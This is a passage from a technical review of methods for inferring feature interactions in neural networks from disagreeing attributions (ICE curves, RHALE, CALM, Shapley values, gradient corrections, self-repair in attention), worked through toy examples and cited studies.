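Parallel curves can be hard to recognise when they start at very different heights. The centred version of the plot subtracts each curve's output at a reference value, usually the lowest or highest in the data, so that parallel curves coincide. The derivative version plots the slopes instead, and for a feature without interactions all the slopes fall on a single curve. Goldstein and colleagues add a panel below this plot showing the standard deviation of the slopes at each feature value. In the example, it is 0.29 everywhere for x₁ and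 zero for x₃, so it distinguishes interactions from curvature in a feature's own effect.

They tried the method on 1,000 samples from a function with an interaction:

Y = 0.2X₁ − 5X₂ + 10X₂ × [X₃ ≥ 0] + noise

The bracket is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the features are uniform between −1 and 1. The effect of X₂ is therefore −5 per unit in half of the samples and 5 in the other half. A boosted decision tree model learned this pattern, but the two groups cancelled in its partial dependence plot, so X₂ appeared to have no meaningful effect. The individual curves rose in one group and fell in the other.

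In a second simulation, Goldstein and colleagues used the plots to check additivity. They generated data from X₁² + X₂ plus noise and fitted a model that could include an interaction between the two features. The curves for X₁ were nearly parallel parabolas, which indicated that the model had learned little interaction. This check concerns the fitted model. They also offer a separate visual test of whether the process that generated the data is additive.

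One example is a random forest that used the average age of the homes in a neighbourhood to help predict the median price in the Boston housing data. The curves of predicted price against age were nearly flat for all neighbourhoods below an age of about 60. Above that age, some sloped up and others down, and the differences added up to as much as 14% of the range of prices. Colouring the curves by the number of rooms suggested that age interacted with the number of rooms. Greater age tended to go with higher predicted prices where homes had more rooms than the median, and with lower prices where they had fewer.

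Because the method sets the feature value artificially, it doesn't need applicants with exactly the same income. But as with marginal Shapley values, the model has to make predictions for combinations of feature values that may never occur.

### Gradients within bins

Gkolemis, Dalamagas and colleagues (2023), in *RHALE*, stay with the actual samples. They extend accumulated local effects, a method that averages the gradients of samples with similar values of a feature and adds up these averages along its range. RHALE also reports the spread around each average, which they call heterogeneity. At a feature value z it is

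σᵢ²(z) = Var(∂ᵢf | xᵢ = z)

For a numerical feature, multiplying this by z² gives the average *DNN2LR* score of the samples with that value. With finite data, samples have to share bins instead of exact values, which lets own curvature back in. Gkolemis and colleagues prove that the expected variance of the gradients in a bin is

average of σᵢ²(z) over the bin + bin error

The bin error is the variance within a bin of the average gradient at each value. For x₃ in the example, a bin of width w has a bin error of w²/3. A single bin from 0 to 1 gives x₃ a variance of 0.333, and ten bins reduce this to 0.0033. The variance for x₁ is 0.083 at any bin width.

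Narrow bins remove the error but contain fewer samples, which makes the estimates noisier, so RHALE chooses bins of different widths. The total true heterogeneity over the whole range doesn't depend on the bin boundaries, so the boundaries that minimise the observed variance also minimise the bin error. The algorithm searches for these boundaries, giving bins with many samples a discount of up to 20% and requiring a minimum number of samples per bin, typically a twentieth of the data. It computes the gradients only once, so trying different boundaries takes little compute, and the search takes a couple of seconds for up to about 100 bins.

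A simulation in the RHALE paper shows how much bin width matters. It used the function 4x₁² + x₂² + x₁x₂, with x₁ uniform on [0, 1] and x₂ equal to x₁ plus noise with a variance of 0.5. The gradient for x₁ is 8x₁ + x₂, so its variance at a fixed x₁ is 0.5. In a single bin over the whole range, the expected variance would be 7.25. The extra 6.75 comes mostly from the curvature of 4x₁² and partly from the tendency of x₂ to rise with x₁. Ten equal bins would reduce the variance to about 0.57. Over 30 runs with 500 samples each, RHALE's automatic binning estimated the average effect and the heterogeneity almost as well as the best fixed width. It did better than any fixed width on a function with straight segments of very different lengths.

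The researchers also trained a neural network on California house prices and compared estimates from 1,000 samples with those from all 15,639 training samples. RHALE's estimates were better than those from almost every fixed bin width. The effects of latitude and median income both varied greatly in size across samples, latitude's more so, but each had the same sign for almost all samples. Prices fell towards the north and rose with income.

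Their comparison with ICE curves is harder to interpret. It uses a function that rises with x₁ + x₂ until the sum reaches 1/2, falls back to zero as the sum approaches 1, and stays there. In the data, x₂ is almost equal to x₁. The function isn't additive, since its outputs at (0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0, 0) are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which gives a four-point contrast of −1. The ICE curves correctly show this interaction by not being parallel. Gkolemis and colleagues count this as an error because they state that x₁ has no interaction and that the correct heterogeneity is therefore zero. RHALE correctly measures little difference in gradients among samples that occur in the data. Someone who wants to know what the network computes should prefer the curves, but RHALE may be preferable for only describing its behaviour on realistic applicants.

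Gradients can also miss an interaction completely. In Goldstein and colleagues' function with the condition on X₃, moving X₃ from −0.5 to 0.5 changes the output by 10X₂. The gradient for X₃ is zero on both sides of the jump, so the gradients don't show the change at any sample. The *RHALE* paper uses this function and takes the zero heterogeneity of X₃ as confirmation that X₃ is unrelated to the output. ICE curves for X₃ would show the interaction as steps of different heights. A neural network with ReLU units would replace the jump with a steep slope, and only the few samples on that slope would have a nonzero gradient for X₃.

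### A heterogeneity index based on curves

Gkolemis, Kavouras and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects*, use heterogeneity to build models that people can read. Their index works with outputs by default, so it can detect a jump. For each sample, it takes the ICE curve and subtracts the curve's own average:

hᵢ(xᵢ, r) = f(xᵢ, r) − average of f(xᵢ, r) over xᵢ

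The next step is to compute the variance of these centred curves at each value of xᵢ. The February 2026 version of the paper averages the variances over all values. A revised version also takes the square root, so that the index has the same units as the output:

Hᵢ = √E[Var(hᵢ | xᵢ)]

For x₁ in the example, the centred curve is (x₁ − ½)x₂. Its variance is (x₁ − ½)²/12, which averages 1/144, so H₁ is 1/12. For x₃, all the centred curves are x₃² − 1/3. H₃ is therefore zero despite the curvature, so the index does not measure a feature's own curvature.

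The centred curve also appears in the proof of the bound on Sobol indices. When the features are independent, Hᵢ² divided by the variance of f equals the total index minus the first-order index. For x₁, this is (1/144) / 0.1375, or about 5%, as before.

The same proof then yields a bound for interactions alone. Subtracting the average curve from each centred curve leaves a function that still averages zero over xᵢ, and whose derivative is the gap between a sample's gradient and the average gradient at that value. A Poincaré inequality therefore gives

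Hᵢ² ≤ C × E[Var(∂ᵢf | xᵢ)]

In the example, the bound is 0.0069 ≤ 0.0084. It implies that if the gradients for a feature nearly agree at each of the feature's values, the feature's interactions can account for only a small part of the output's variance. The bound holds for independent features whose distribution satisfies the Poincaré inequality, and it applies to ReLU networks because it uses only first derivatives.

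The 2026 paper uses heterogeneity to divide the data into regions where a feature behaves almost additively. The result is a conditionally additive local model (CALM), which has several curves for a feature and selects one based on the values of other features. In a model of bicycle rentals, for example, 8 am adds 246 rentals to the prediction on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off.

A proposition supports this use of the index. Suppose that a reference model is a sum of one contribution per feature, where each contribution may include interactions. Suppose also that each feature is independent of the others within its regions, and that the curves fit perfectly. Then the smallest possible mean squared error of a CALM, measured against the reference model, is at most

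d × Σᵢ Σᵣ P(region r of feature i) × (heterogeneity of feature i in region r)²

This is because the best single curve in a region is the average of the samples' curves, and its mean squared error is their variance. If the heterogeneity is zero in every region, the curves miss no interactions. The factor d makes the bound loose. The bound also applies to the heterogeneity of the assumed contributions, for which the algorithm has to substitute the heterogeneity of the reference model's centred curves.

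To choose the regions for a feature, the algorithm tries splits on each of the other features and keeps the one that reduces the heterogeneity most. In the example, splitting the data at x₂ = ½ halves the spread of x₂ in each part, so H₁ falls from 1/12 to 1/24. Splitting on x₃ leaves H₁ unchanged. The February version accepted a split only if the index fell by at least 20%. The revised version, with the square root, requires a fall of at least 5% and at least 10 samples on each side. By default, the algorithm uses at most two levels of splits, which gives up to four curves per feature.

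An interaction between x₁ and x₂ makes the effects of both features more heterogeneous, so the algorithm would propose splitting x₁'s effect by the value of x₂ and x₂'s effect by the value of x₁, although one of these splits is enough. The revised algorithm therefore adds the proposed splits one feature at a time and stops when the next feature's splits would explain less than one additional percentage point of the reference model's variance.

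On synthetic data in which the signs of two features determined the effect of a third, CALM explained 99% of the variance, compared with 48% for an additive model. On real data sets where boosted trees predicted better than an additive model, CALM closed a median of 37% of the gap for numerical outcomes and 31% for categorical ones. The decision whether to split a feature was also fairly stable, since for 77% of the 376 features in 24 data sets it was the same in all five models trained on different parts of the data.

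When features are correlated, it is harder to tell which of them a given feature interacts with. If income interacts with age, and age is closely related to years of employment, splitting the samples by either age or years of employment will lower the heterogeneity of income's effect. Gkolemis and colleagues acknowledge that the chosen splitting condition may not be unique in such cases.

### Separate scores for curvature and interaction

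Najafi, Luo and Liu (2025), in *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis*, keep the variance of the gradient over all samples but report other derivatives with it. Each feature has four scores. Impact is the average absolute gradient, and the other three are

Volatility = Var(∂ᵢf)

Non-linearity = E|∂ᵢᵢf|

Interaction = Σⱼ E|∂ᵢⱼf|, over all j other than i

Volatility mixes a feature's own curvature with its interactions, for the same reason Morris's standard deviation does. The other two scores show which is present. For the function x₁x₂ + x₃², those two scores are as follows:

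| Feature | Volatility | Non-linearity | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.083 | 0 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0.083 | 0 | 1 |
| x₃ | 0.333 | 2 | 0 |

To get usable second derivatives from a ReLU network, Najafi and colleagues replace each ReLU during the analysis with a smooth approximation called Softplus:

s(x) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βx))

A larger β brings Softplus closer to ReLU but concentrates the second derivative in a narrower band around the kink, where few samples may fall. A smaller β spreads the second derivative over more samples but changes the network's function more. The scores therefore apply to a slightly different network from the one that makes the predictions.

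One experiment reproduces the problem with x₃ in a trained network. The researchers generated synthetic loan data with curved effects and interactions but no simple linear effects, trained a small network on it, and obtained these scores.

| Feature | Volatility | Non-linearity | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt-to-income ratio | 4.07 | 6.94 | 0.32 |
| Risk of the loan's purpose | 2.45 | 0.66 | 6.90 |
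| Number of recent inquiries | 2.19 | 0.56 | 5.34 |
| Employment stability | 0.26 | 0.14 | 2.04 |

The debt-to-income ratio has the highest volatility and the lowest interaction score, so an analyst who treated gradient variance as a sign of interaction would have started with the wrong feature. Najafi and colleagues used the separate scores to add the square of the debt-to-income ratio and the product of loan purpose and recent inquiries as inputs to a linear regression. With these inputs, the regression explained 70% of the variance, up from 1%.

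Volatility did help in another synthetic loan data set, where the debt-to-income ratio mattered for personal loans but not for business loans. Volatility was 4.19 for the personal-loan indicator and 2.30 for the ratio, compared with 0.003 for annual income.

A further test compared networks trained on two data sets. In the first, the length of an applicant's credit history interacted with the number of recent inquiries. The second omitted the inquiries and the interaction, and the remaining features had only linear effects on the outcome. The SHAP importance of credit history length was 7.56 with the first data set and 0.44 with the second, and its interaction score was 2.45 with the first and 0.18 with the second. This supports the interpretation that most of the feature's importance in the first data set came from the interaction.

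In the network trained on the additive outcome, however, the interaction scores of the four features ranged from 0.04 to 0.41. Annual income, the strongest linear predictor, had the highest score, compared with 0.34 in the data set with the interaction. Training had left some mixed curvature in the network that the outcome didn't contain, so a score of this size would be weak evidence of an interaction in the data.

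## When the inference fails

A lender who infers an interaction from disagreeing attributions can be wrong, because attributions can disagree when no interaction worth knowing about exists. They can also agree when two features interact strongly. Comparing applicants who share a feature value rules out one cause of false alarms, the feature's own nonlinear effect, but several others remain.

### Probabilities instead of logits

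Attributions for a probability disagree across samples even in logistic regression, because the gradient contains the factor p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 at a logit of 0 and 0.045 at a logit of 3, so a feature's gradient is more than five times as large when the predicted probability is 0.5 as when it is about 0.95.

*DNN2LR* uses gradients of the probability, so it would find inconsistencies here too. Suppose that among the applicants with any given feature value, 90% have a logit of 3 and 10%, the undecided ones, have a logit of 0. The average of p(1 − p) is then about 0.066. The undecided applicants lie 0.184 above it and the others 0.020 below it, and squaring these deviations makes the undecided applicants' scores 81 times as high. Because all their features score high together, the method's counting step would pair the fields with the largest weights, even though the model's logit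 contains no interactions.

The remedy is to attribute the logit instead of the probability. An analyst who has only the gradients of the probability can divide them by p(1 − p) to get the exact gradients of the logit.

Networks that choose between several classes need more care. They compute one logit per class, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that adding the same function to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but can change the logits' gradients arbitrarily. For example, take two classes with the logits

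z₁ = x₁ + x₁x₂ and z₂ = x₁x₂ − x₂

Each logit contains a product, so its gradients vary across samples. The difference between the logits is x₁ + x₂, which is additive, and only this difference affects the prediction. With several classes, attributing the difference between two logits is therefore safer than attributing a single logit.

### Directions without data

A categorical input occupies only a few points in the space where a network computes gradients. One-hot encoding, for example, represents a DNA base by four numbers, with a 1 for the base present and 0 for the other three. These numbers always add up to 1, so the network is never trained on any other sum, but the gradient also measures how the output would change if the sum changed.

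A field with two categories is enough to make attributions disagree for this reason. Let a = 1 and b = 0 for a teacher, and the reverse for a nurse. Suppose a network has learned

f = a + x₂ + 5(a + b − 1)x₂

For every real applicant, a + b is 1, so the last term is zero and the output is a + x₂. But the gradient with respect to a is 1 + 5x₂, so teachers get an attribution of 1 when x₂ = 0 and 6 when x₂ = 1.

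Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, propose a correction that takes one line of code. At each position in the sequence, it subtracts the average gradient over all A categories from the gradient for each category:

corrected Gₐ = Gₐ − (1/A) Σ G

This removes the part of the gradient perpendicular to the plane of valid inputs. In the example, the average of the two gradients is 0.5 + 5x₂, so the corrected attribution for "teacher" is 0.5 for any value of x₂.

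Majdandzic and colleagues measured the size of the invalid part in practice by the angle between the gradient and that plane. The angle is 0° when the gradient has no invalid part and 90° when all of it is invalid. In convolutional networks trained on sequences of 200 bases, the angle exceeded 30° at about 20–40% of positions, 45° at 10–20%, and 60° at 5–15%. They also trained each of their models for synthetic data 50 times from different random weights. They had placed the meaningful patterns in these sequences themselves, so they could check the attributions against them. The correction consistently brought the attributions closer to the known patterns. Larger random starting weights made the problem worse, which fits the explanation, since nothing in training pushes the network to remove random behaviour where there are no data.

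The correction doesn't fix everything, as Majdandzic and colleagues acknowledge. A network is also free to bend between two valid points. The function

f = a + x₂ + a(a − 1)x₂

again equals a + x₂ for every real applicant, because a(a − 1) is zero when a is 0 or 1. But its corrected gradient for a teacher is (1 + x₂)/2, which still varies with x₂.

Categories that never occur in the data can also make attributions disagree. *Representable but Unlearned* (2026) examines a data set of 30,483 RNA sequences in which the fourth base is always G. A network could contain a term θ × x_A for an A at that position, which would be zero for every sequence in the data. The corrected gradient for the G would still be −θ/4, so if θ depended on a neighbouring base, the scores would disagree across samples.

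Embeddings leave more room for such behaviour. The network in *DNN2LR* represents each category with ten numbers. If a field has three categories, their embeddings lie in a single plane, which leaves at least eight directions without any data. Replacing the category with another real one and recording how the output changes is more reliable than correcting the gradient. Geneticists do this when they mutate one base at a time in a computer model, and Majdandzic and colleagues note that the method needs no correction. An embedding or one-hot vector of zeros can't serve as the replacement because it doesn't represent a real category. In the teacher example, occlusion with zeros gives 1 + 5x₂, the same misleading result as the gradient.

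### Small, rapid ripples

A function can be almost additive and still have gradients that vary widely. Take

f = x₁ + x₂ + 0.01 sin(100x₁x₂)

The term 0.01 sin(100x₁x₂) changes the output by at most 0.01, but with it the gradient for x₁ is 1 + x₂ cos(100x₁x₂). At x₁ = 1, this gradient is 0.10 when x₂ = 0.97 and 1.86 when x₂ = 1. The term is strictly an interaction, but a negligible one, since no four-point contrast can exceed 0.04. The Poincaré inequality doesn't help here because it gives only an upper bound on interaction strength, so large differences between gradients don't guarantee strong interactions.

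In 2017, Balduzzi and colleagues called irregular gradients in deep networks the shattered gradients problem. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) traced the scattered look of image gradients to the network's architecture, including its use of ReLUs. On that view, the variation is a property of the function the network computes rather than noise. Even so, it is of little use to a lender who wants to know which features to cross.

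Occlusion is a simple fix because it measures the change in output over a realistic step. With a baseline of 0, the occlusion score for x₁ = 1 stays between 0.99 and 1.01. Integrated gradients also works well here because it averages the gradient along a path and gives x₁ + 0.005 sin(100x₁x₂).

Another option is SmoothGrad, which Majdandzic and colleagues used with 25 noisy copies of each sample and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. Around the point (1, 1) in the example, noise of that size makes the cosine average out to almost zero, but with 25 copies the average has a random error of about 0.14. Using the same 25 noise vectors for every sample is an easy precaution, because samples that share the feature value then get exactly equal averages if the function is additive.

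However, smoothing can make attributions less faithful to the model. In *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability*, Dejl, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared attribution methods on tabular data by their infidelity, which measures how badly the scores predict the model's output when several inputs change substantially. In ordinary fully connected networks, SmoothGrad did worse than gradient times input on all seven data sets. On the HELOC home equity credit data, SmoothGrad's infidelity for smaller changes was 16.5, compared with 14.5 for gradient times input.

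Another approach uses gradients from the whole training set to filter the gradient of one sample. It relies on the average gradient outer product (AGOP), a matrix whose entries are averages of products of gradients:

Mᵢⱼ = average of gᵢgⱼ

*Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product* (2026) explains that positive and negative gradients for the same feature don't cancel in the average gradient outer product, as they can when the gradients themselves are averaged. In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) removes the directions of M whose eigenvalues are at most 1% of the largest, multiplies a sample's gradient by the resulting matrix, and then multiplies each entry by the feature's distance from its training mean.

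Katakam tested this on synthetic data with 20 features, of which only five or six mattered. On linear data, AGOP-IxG gave the irrelevant features 7% of the total attribution, compared with 30% for gradient times input. On data with products of features, AGOP-IxG gave them 40% and gradient times input gave them 54%. The advantage didn't carry over to a test on two real data sets, where Katakam removed the features each method ranked highest and retrained the network. All five methods performed about equally, with AGOP-IxG last on census data and third on credit card defaults.

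However, this filter can create the kind of disagreement between samples that it is meant to remove. For the additive function x₁ + x₂², with x₂ equal to 0 or 1 equally often, the gradient is (1, 0) or (1, 2), so M has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 2). Multiplying the gradient by M turns the entry for x₁ into 1 when x₂ = 0 and 3 when x₂ = 1, because the filter mixes the curvature of x₂ into the score of x₁.

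Katakam also rescales each sample's scores so their absolute values sum to 1. This rescaling alone makes attributions disagree. For x₁ + x₂ with a baseline of 0, the share of x₁ = 1 is 50% if x₂ = 1 but 25% if x₂ = 3. Such scores can rank the features within a sample but aren't suitable for detecting interactions across samples.

### Correlated features and conditional Shapley values

Conditional Shapley values depend on the data as well as the model. Consider the additive function f = x₁ + x₂, where both features have a standard normal distribution and their correlation is 0.8. Someone who knows only x₁ would predict 0.8x₁ for x₂, so the expected output is

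v({1}) = x₁ + 0.8x₁ = 1.8x₁

and likewise v({2}) = 1.8x₂. The expected output without any information is 0. As *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) does for linear models in general, we can average the contributions of x₁ over the two orders:

φ₁ = ½ [1.8x₁ + (x₁ + x₂ − 1.8x₂)] = 1.4x₁ − 0.4x₂

If x₁ = 1, its attribution is 1 when x₂ = 1 and 1.8 when x₂ = −1. In the second case, x₁ gets credit for an output higher than x₂ would lead us to expect. The model has no interactions, and the disagreement comes entirely from the correlation between x₁ and x₂.

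A feature that the model ignores can also receive credit. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses the function f = x₁ with two binary features. Suppose each feature equals 1 in half of the samples and the two features are equal in 90% of the samples. Then the conditional Shapley value of x₂ = 1 is 0.2, although x₂ has no effect on the output. The attribution for x₁ = 1 is 0.3 if x₂ = 1 and 0.7 if x₂ = 0.

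Marginal (or interventional) Shapley values avoid both problems. For a linear model, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives the attribution as βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where βᵢ is the feature's coefficient and μᵢ is its average. This depends only on the feature's own value, so the attributions in the two examples above agree.

Researchers disagree about whether the marginal version should be the default. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend it for almost all uses because the conditional version confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version in risk management because the marginal version evaluates the model on combinations that never occur. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that the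 choice depends on the application. In their tests, one version worked better for credit risk and the other for biological discovery.

The marginal version is the safer of the two for detecting interactions in a network, because its attributions agree whenever the function is additive. When the attributions disagree, the objection by Aas and colleagues still matters, because the interaction may exist only at combinations of values that no applicant has.

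### Sampling error

Programs usually estimate Shapley values from a random sample of feature orders. In the toy model of self-employment and loans, applicant B's self-employment adds either 1 or 3 to the logit, depending on the order. The average over m random orders has a standard error of 1/√m, which is 0.32 for ten orders and 0.1 for 100. Suppose two self-employed applicants both have loans but live in different regions, which the model ignores. Both have a true Shapley value of 2 for self-employment, but with ten orders each, their estimates would typically differ by about 0.45, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that region interacts with self-employment.

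Random orders can make a feature appear to interact with the wrong feature, but only if it does interact with some other feature. A feature that interacts with no other adds the same amount in every order, so with a fixed baseline even a single order gives its exact value.

Averaging over a random background sample removes this protection. Katakam computed SHAP values with 200 background samples. For an additive function and a feature with a weight and standard deviation of 1, the average over 200 samples has a standard error of about 0.07. This error makes applicants' attribution scores differ by chance if the program draws a new background for each applicant, but it cancels out of the comparison if the program uses the same background for everyone.

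A direct check is to compute one sample's attributions several times with different random seeds. Differences in attributions between samples mean little unless they clearly exceed the differences between these repeated runs.

### Positions whose meaning changes

A column in tabular data has the same meaning in every row, but the pixel in row 40 and column 60 of a photograph may show part of a cat in one image and part of the sky in another. Even if its brightness is the same in both, we have no reason to expect equal attributions. The network combines the pixel with its neighbours, so the disagreement does reflect an interaction of sorts, but we learn from it only that the network recognises shapes, as practically every image classifier does.

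The image version of AGOP, in *AGOP as Explanation* (2026), weights the gradient at each pixel position by that position's typical gradient size in the training set. This suppresses isolated spikes and favours positions that are consistently important. It seems well suited to centred images such as scanned digits, but less so to photographs in which the object can appear anywhere.

DNA sequences have the same problem, because a motif, a short pattern with a biological function, can begin at many positions. Liu, Zeng and Gifford (2019), in *Visualizing complex feature interactions and feature sharing in genomic deep neural networks*, solve it by comparing convolutional filters instead of positions, since a filter responds to the same pattern wherever it occurs. They average each filter's importance over all positions to get one comparable number for each pattern. The equivalent for images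 is to align them first or to compare detected objects or parts.

### Flat regions and partners that never vary

The opposite error occurs when attributions agree even though the features interact. One cause is saturation, where the output has reached a limit and small changes to the input no longer affect it. *Deep Learning and Explainable AI* (2025), a review of genetic applications, warns that gradients can then become so small that they bias estimates of a feature's importance.

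Take f = min(1, x₁ + x₂) and three samples that all have x₁ = 1.

| Attribution for x₁ | x₂ = 0.5 | x₂ = 1 | x₂ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion, baseline 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

The gradients agree because all three samples lie in the flat region. Occlusion reveals the interaction only if the data include a sample with x₂ below 1. Integrated gradients gives different values in all three samples because its path begins outside the flat region.

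A sigmoid output also saturates. At a logit of 10, its derivative, p(1 − p), is about 0.000045. If the gradient of the logit were 1 for one such sample and 6 for another, the gradients of the probability would differ by only about 0.0002. Attributing the logit instead also avoids this problem, but it doesn't fix saturated hidden units.

Agreement is also uninformative when the partner never varies, as with the G at the fourth position in the RNA data, and almost as uninformative when the partner rarely varies. If only 1% of teachers have the partner value that changes the effect of being a teacher, a random sample of 100 teachers has a 37% chance of containing none of them. An analyst should therefore count how often each possible partner varies among the samples that share the feature before treating agreement as evidence.

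If the partner is artificially set to a value that never appeared in training and the network is run again, the result may reflect little more than the network's random starting weights, and another training run could give a different answer.

### Changes at right angles to the embedding

*DNN2LR* can also miss some disagreements. It projects the gap between gradients onto the feature's embedding, so a change at right angles to the embedding adds nothing to the score. The paper's example network, which multiplies two embeddings, can show this. Suppose "teacher" has the embedding (1, 2), "nurse" has (2, 1), and the two regions have (3, 0) and (1, 1). The outputs are as follows.

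| Occupation | Region (3, 0) | Region (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 3 | 3 |
| Nurse | 6 | 3 |

The gradient for a teacher is the region's embedding, so it changes from (3, 0) to (1, 1). Its dot product with (1, 2) is 3 in both cases, so the inconsistency score for teachers is zero. Yet the four-point contrast is 3 − 3 − 6 + 3 = −3. Occupation and region interact, since being a nurse instead of a teacher raises the output by 3 in one region and not at all in the other.

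Exact cancellation should be rare, and here the interaction would show up in the nurses' scores. But the score can lose a lot of information even without exact cancellation. If the gradient of a ten-dimensional embedding changes in a random direction, on average only a tenth of the squared change lies along the embedding.

Using the squared length of the whole gap would fix this, but it would also bring back the directions without data, where the gradient can vary arbitrarily. Replacing "teacher" with "nurse" and comparing the change in output across regions avoids both errors, because every input is then a real category.

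### Conflicts that cancel

Dejl and colleagues study features that cancel each other inside a unit. In their example, a unit estimates the risk of a heart attack:

f = relu(0.9x₁ − x₂)

Here x₁ = 1 means that the patient has chest pain, and x₂ = 1 means that the pain gets worse with breathing, which makes a heart problem less likely. The output is 0.9 with chest pain alone. When both features are 1, the output and both gradients are 0.

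They define two features as conflicting when removing one and then also the other changes the output in opposite directions. The size of the conflict is the magnitude of the smaller change. In the example, the output is 0 with all features present, rises to 0.9 without x₂, and returns to 0 when x₁ is also removed, so the conflict has size 0.9.

A conflict can occur without an interaction. The linear function x₁ − x₂ also has a conflict when both features are 1, but it is additive. The heart-attack unit is different because its ReLU sets the negative result to zero, so its four-point contrast is 0 − 0.9 − 0 + 0 = −0.9.

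Dejl and colleagues developed Conflict-Aware Feature-wise Explanations (CAFE) to make conflicts visible. It carries positive and negative contributions through the network separately, so they don't cancel at each unit. A setting c, between 0 and 1, determines how much of a blocked contribution counts. The next table compares CAFE at c = 1 with four other methods, all with a baseline of zero. Each cell gives the scores of two patients who share the feature.

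| Method | Chest pain: without and with x₂ | Worse with breathing: without and with x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.9, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.9, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Occlusion | 0.9, 0 | 0, −0.9 |
| Shapley value | 0.9, 0.45 | 0, −0.45 |
| CAFE, c = 1 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0, −0.9 |

The gradient for "worse with breathing" is zero for every patient who has the symptom, even though its only function is to block the effect of chest pain. Integrated gradients also misses this because the unit is off along the whole path. CAFE finds the blocked effect, but it gives chest pain full credit even when the other symptom blocks it, so the scores for chest pain agree. Every method in the table shows the interaction for at least one of the two features, so it is worth comparing scores for both features in a suspected pair.

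Dejl and colleagues report that conflicts are common, involving on average 49% of the units in their fully connected networks and 30% in FT-Transformers, a kind of transformer for tabular data. They counted inactive units with nonzero inputs, a generous measure because it includes units whose inputs don't conflict. For example, relu(−x₁ − x₂) is inactive when both features are 1, but both push in the same direction.

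In fully connected networks, no comparably fast method had lower infidelity than CAFE at c = 0.5 on any of the seven data sets. On HELOC, CAFE's infidelity for smaller changes was 11.9, compared with 13.8 for integrated gradients. Sampled Shapley values took more than ten times as long and were clearly better only on Covertype. These results support using CAFE to explain single samples, but its behaviour on chest pain suggests caution when comparing samples.

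### Self-repair in language models

One component of a language model can hide the effect of another by taking over its work, which researchers call self-repair. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) identifies a form of self-repair in attention. Suppose a model attends to three positions with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the positions have values of 1, 1 and 0. The output is the weighted sum, 1. Removing the first attention score makes the softmax move its weight to the second position, which has the same value, so the output remains 1. Removing only the second score also leaves the output at 1. Removing both shifts the weight to the third position, and the output falls to 0.

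The four-point contrast is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, but occlusion gives each of the two scores an attribution of zero. The attributions would agree across any set of prompts that all contain the same duplicate, so the interaction would show up only in a prompt without the second copy.

Gradients fail for the same reason. Edin and colleagues derive the gradient for attention score aⱼ as

∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ × Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

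where z is the output, sₖ is the attention weight of position k, and gₖ is the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. If all the positions with substantial weights contribute equally, the differences gⱼ − gₖ are zero for those positions. Only positions with tiny weights remain in the sum. With weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and values of 1, 1 and 0, the gradient for the first score is 0.49 × 0.02, or about 0.01, although the gradient for its weight is 1.

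They looked for such cases among the most important 1% of attention weights in several language models and found them in every input, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and data set. In these cases, removing the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one separately.

Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), changes how gradients pass backwards through three operations:

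- In attention, it recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature, which evens out the weights. At their chosen temperature of 2, the weights in the last example become about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09, and the product that was 0.01 rises to 0.04.
- In layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations, it treats the scaling factor as a constant. Otherwise, rescaling partly compensates for any component that an analyst removes.
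- Where the network multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input, it halves the gradient. If the quantities are 4x and 5x and x = 3, their product is 180, but gradient times input gives 360.

GIM averaged 2.13 on a benchmark for finding the connections responsible for a language model's behaviour, compared with 1.56 for the best of the other methods with results for every task. On a second measure, which ignores the sign of the attributions, the two methods performed about equally. Edin and colleagues also tested attributions to input tokens, using seven models and six data sets. GIM came first in most combinations of model and data set, but AttnLRP, the version of relevance propagation for transformers, was sometimes better.

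It is less clear how much of this improvement comes from correcting self-repair in attention. On questions from BoolQ, Gemma-2 2B lost 0.59 of its confidence in its answer when the tokens that GIM ranked highest were removed. The loss was 0.53 without the temperature adjustment, but only 0.09 without the halving. In some other combinations, leaving out the temperature adjustment improved the result. The temperature was also chosen using two of the six data sets, which slightly favours GIM on those two.

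Edin and colleagues acknowledge that measuring a joint effect isn't always appropriate. If a change in the input would affect only one of the two attention scores, the single effect of zero is correct. GIM's modified gradients are also no longer derivatives of the network's output, so the proof that additive functions produce agreement across samples doesn't apply to them. Removing suspected duplicates together as well as separately is a more direct check for self-repair.

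### The XOR failure in genomic networks

Liu, Zeng and Gifford tested whether attribution maps could reveal a known interaction between DNA motifs. They created 100,000 sequences containing motifs from a set of three, plus 20,000 random sequences. A sequence was positive if it contained CAGGTC and exactly one of GCTCAT and CGCTTG. Write c for the presence of CAGGTC, and a and b for the other two. The label is then

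c × (a + b − 2ab)

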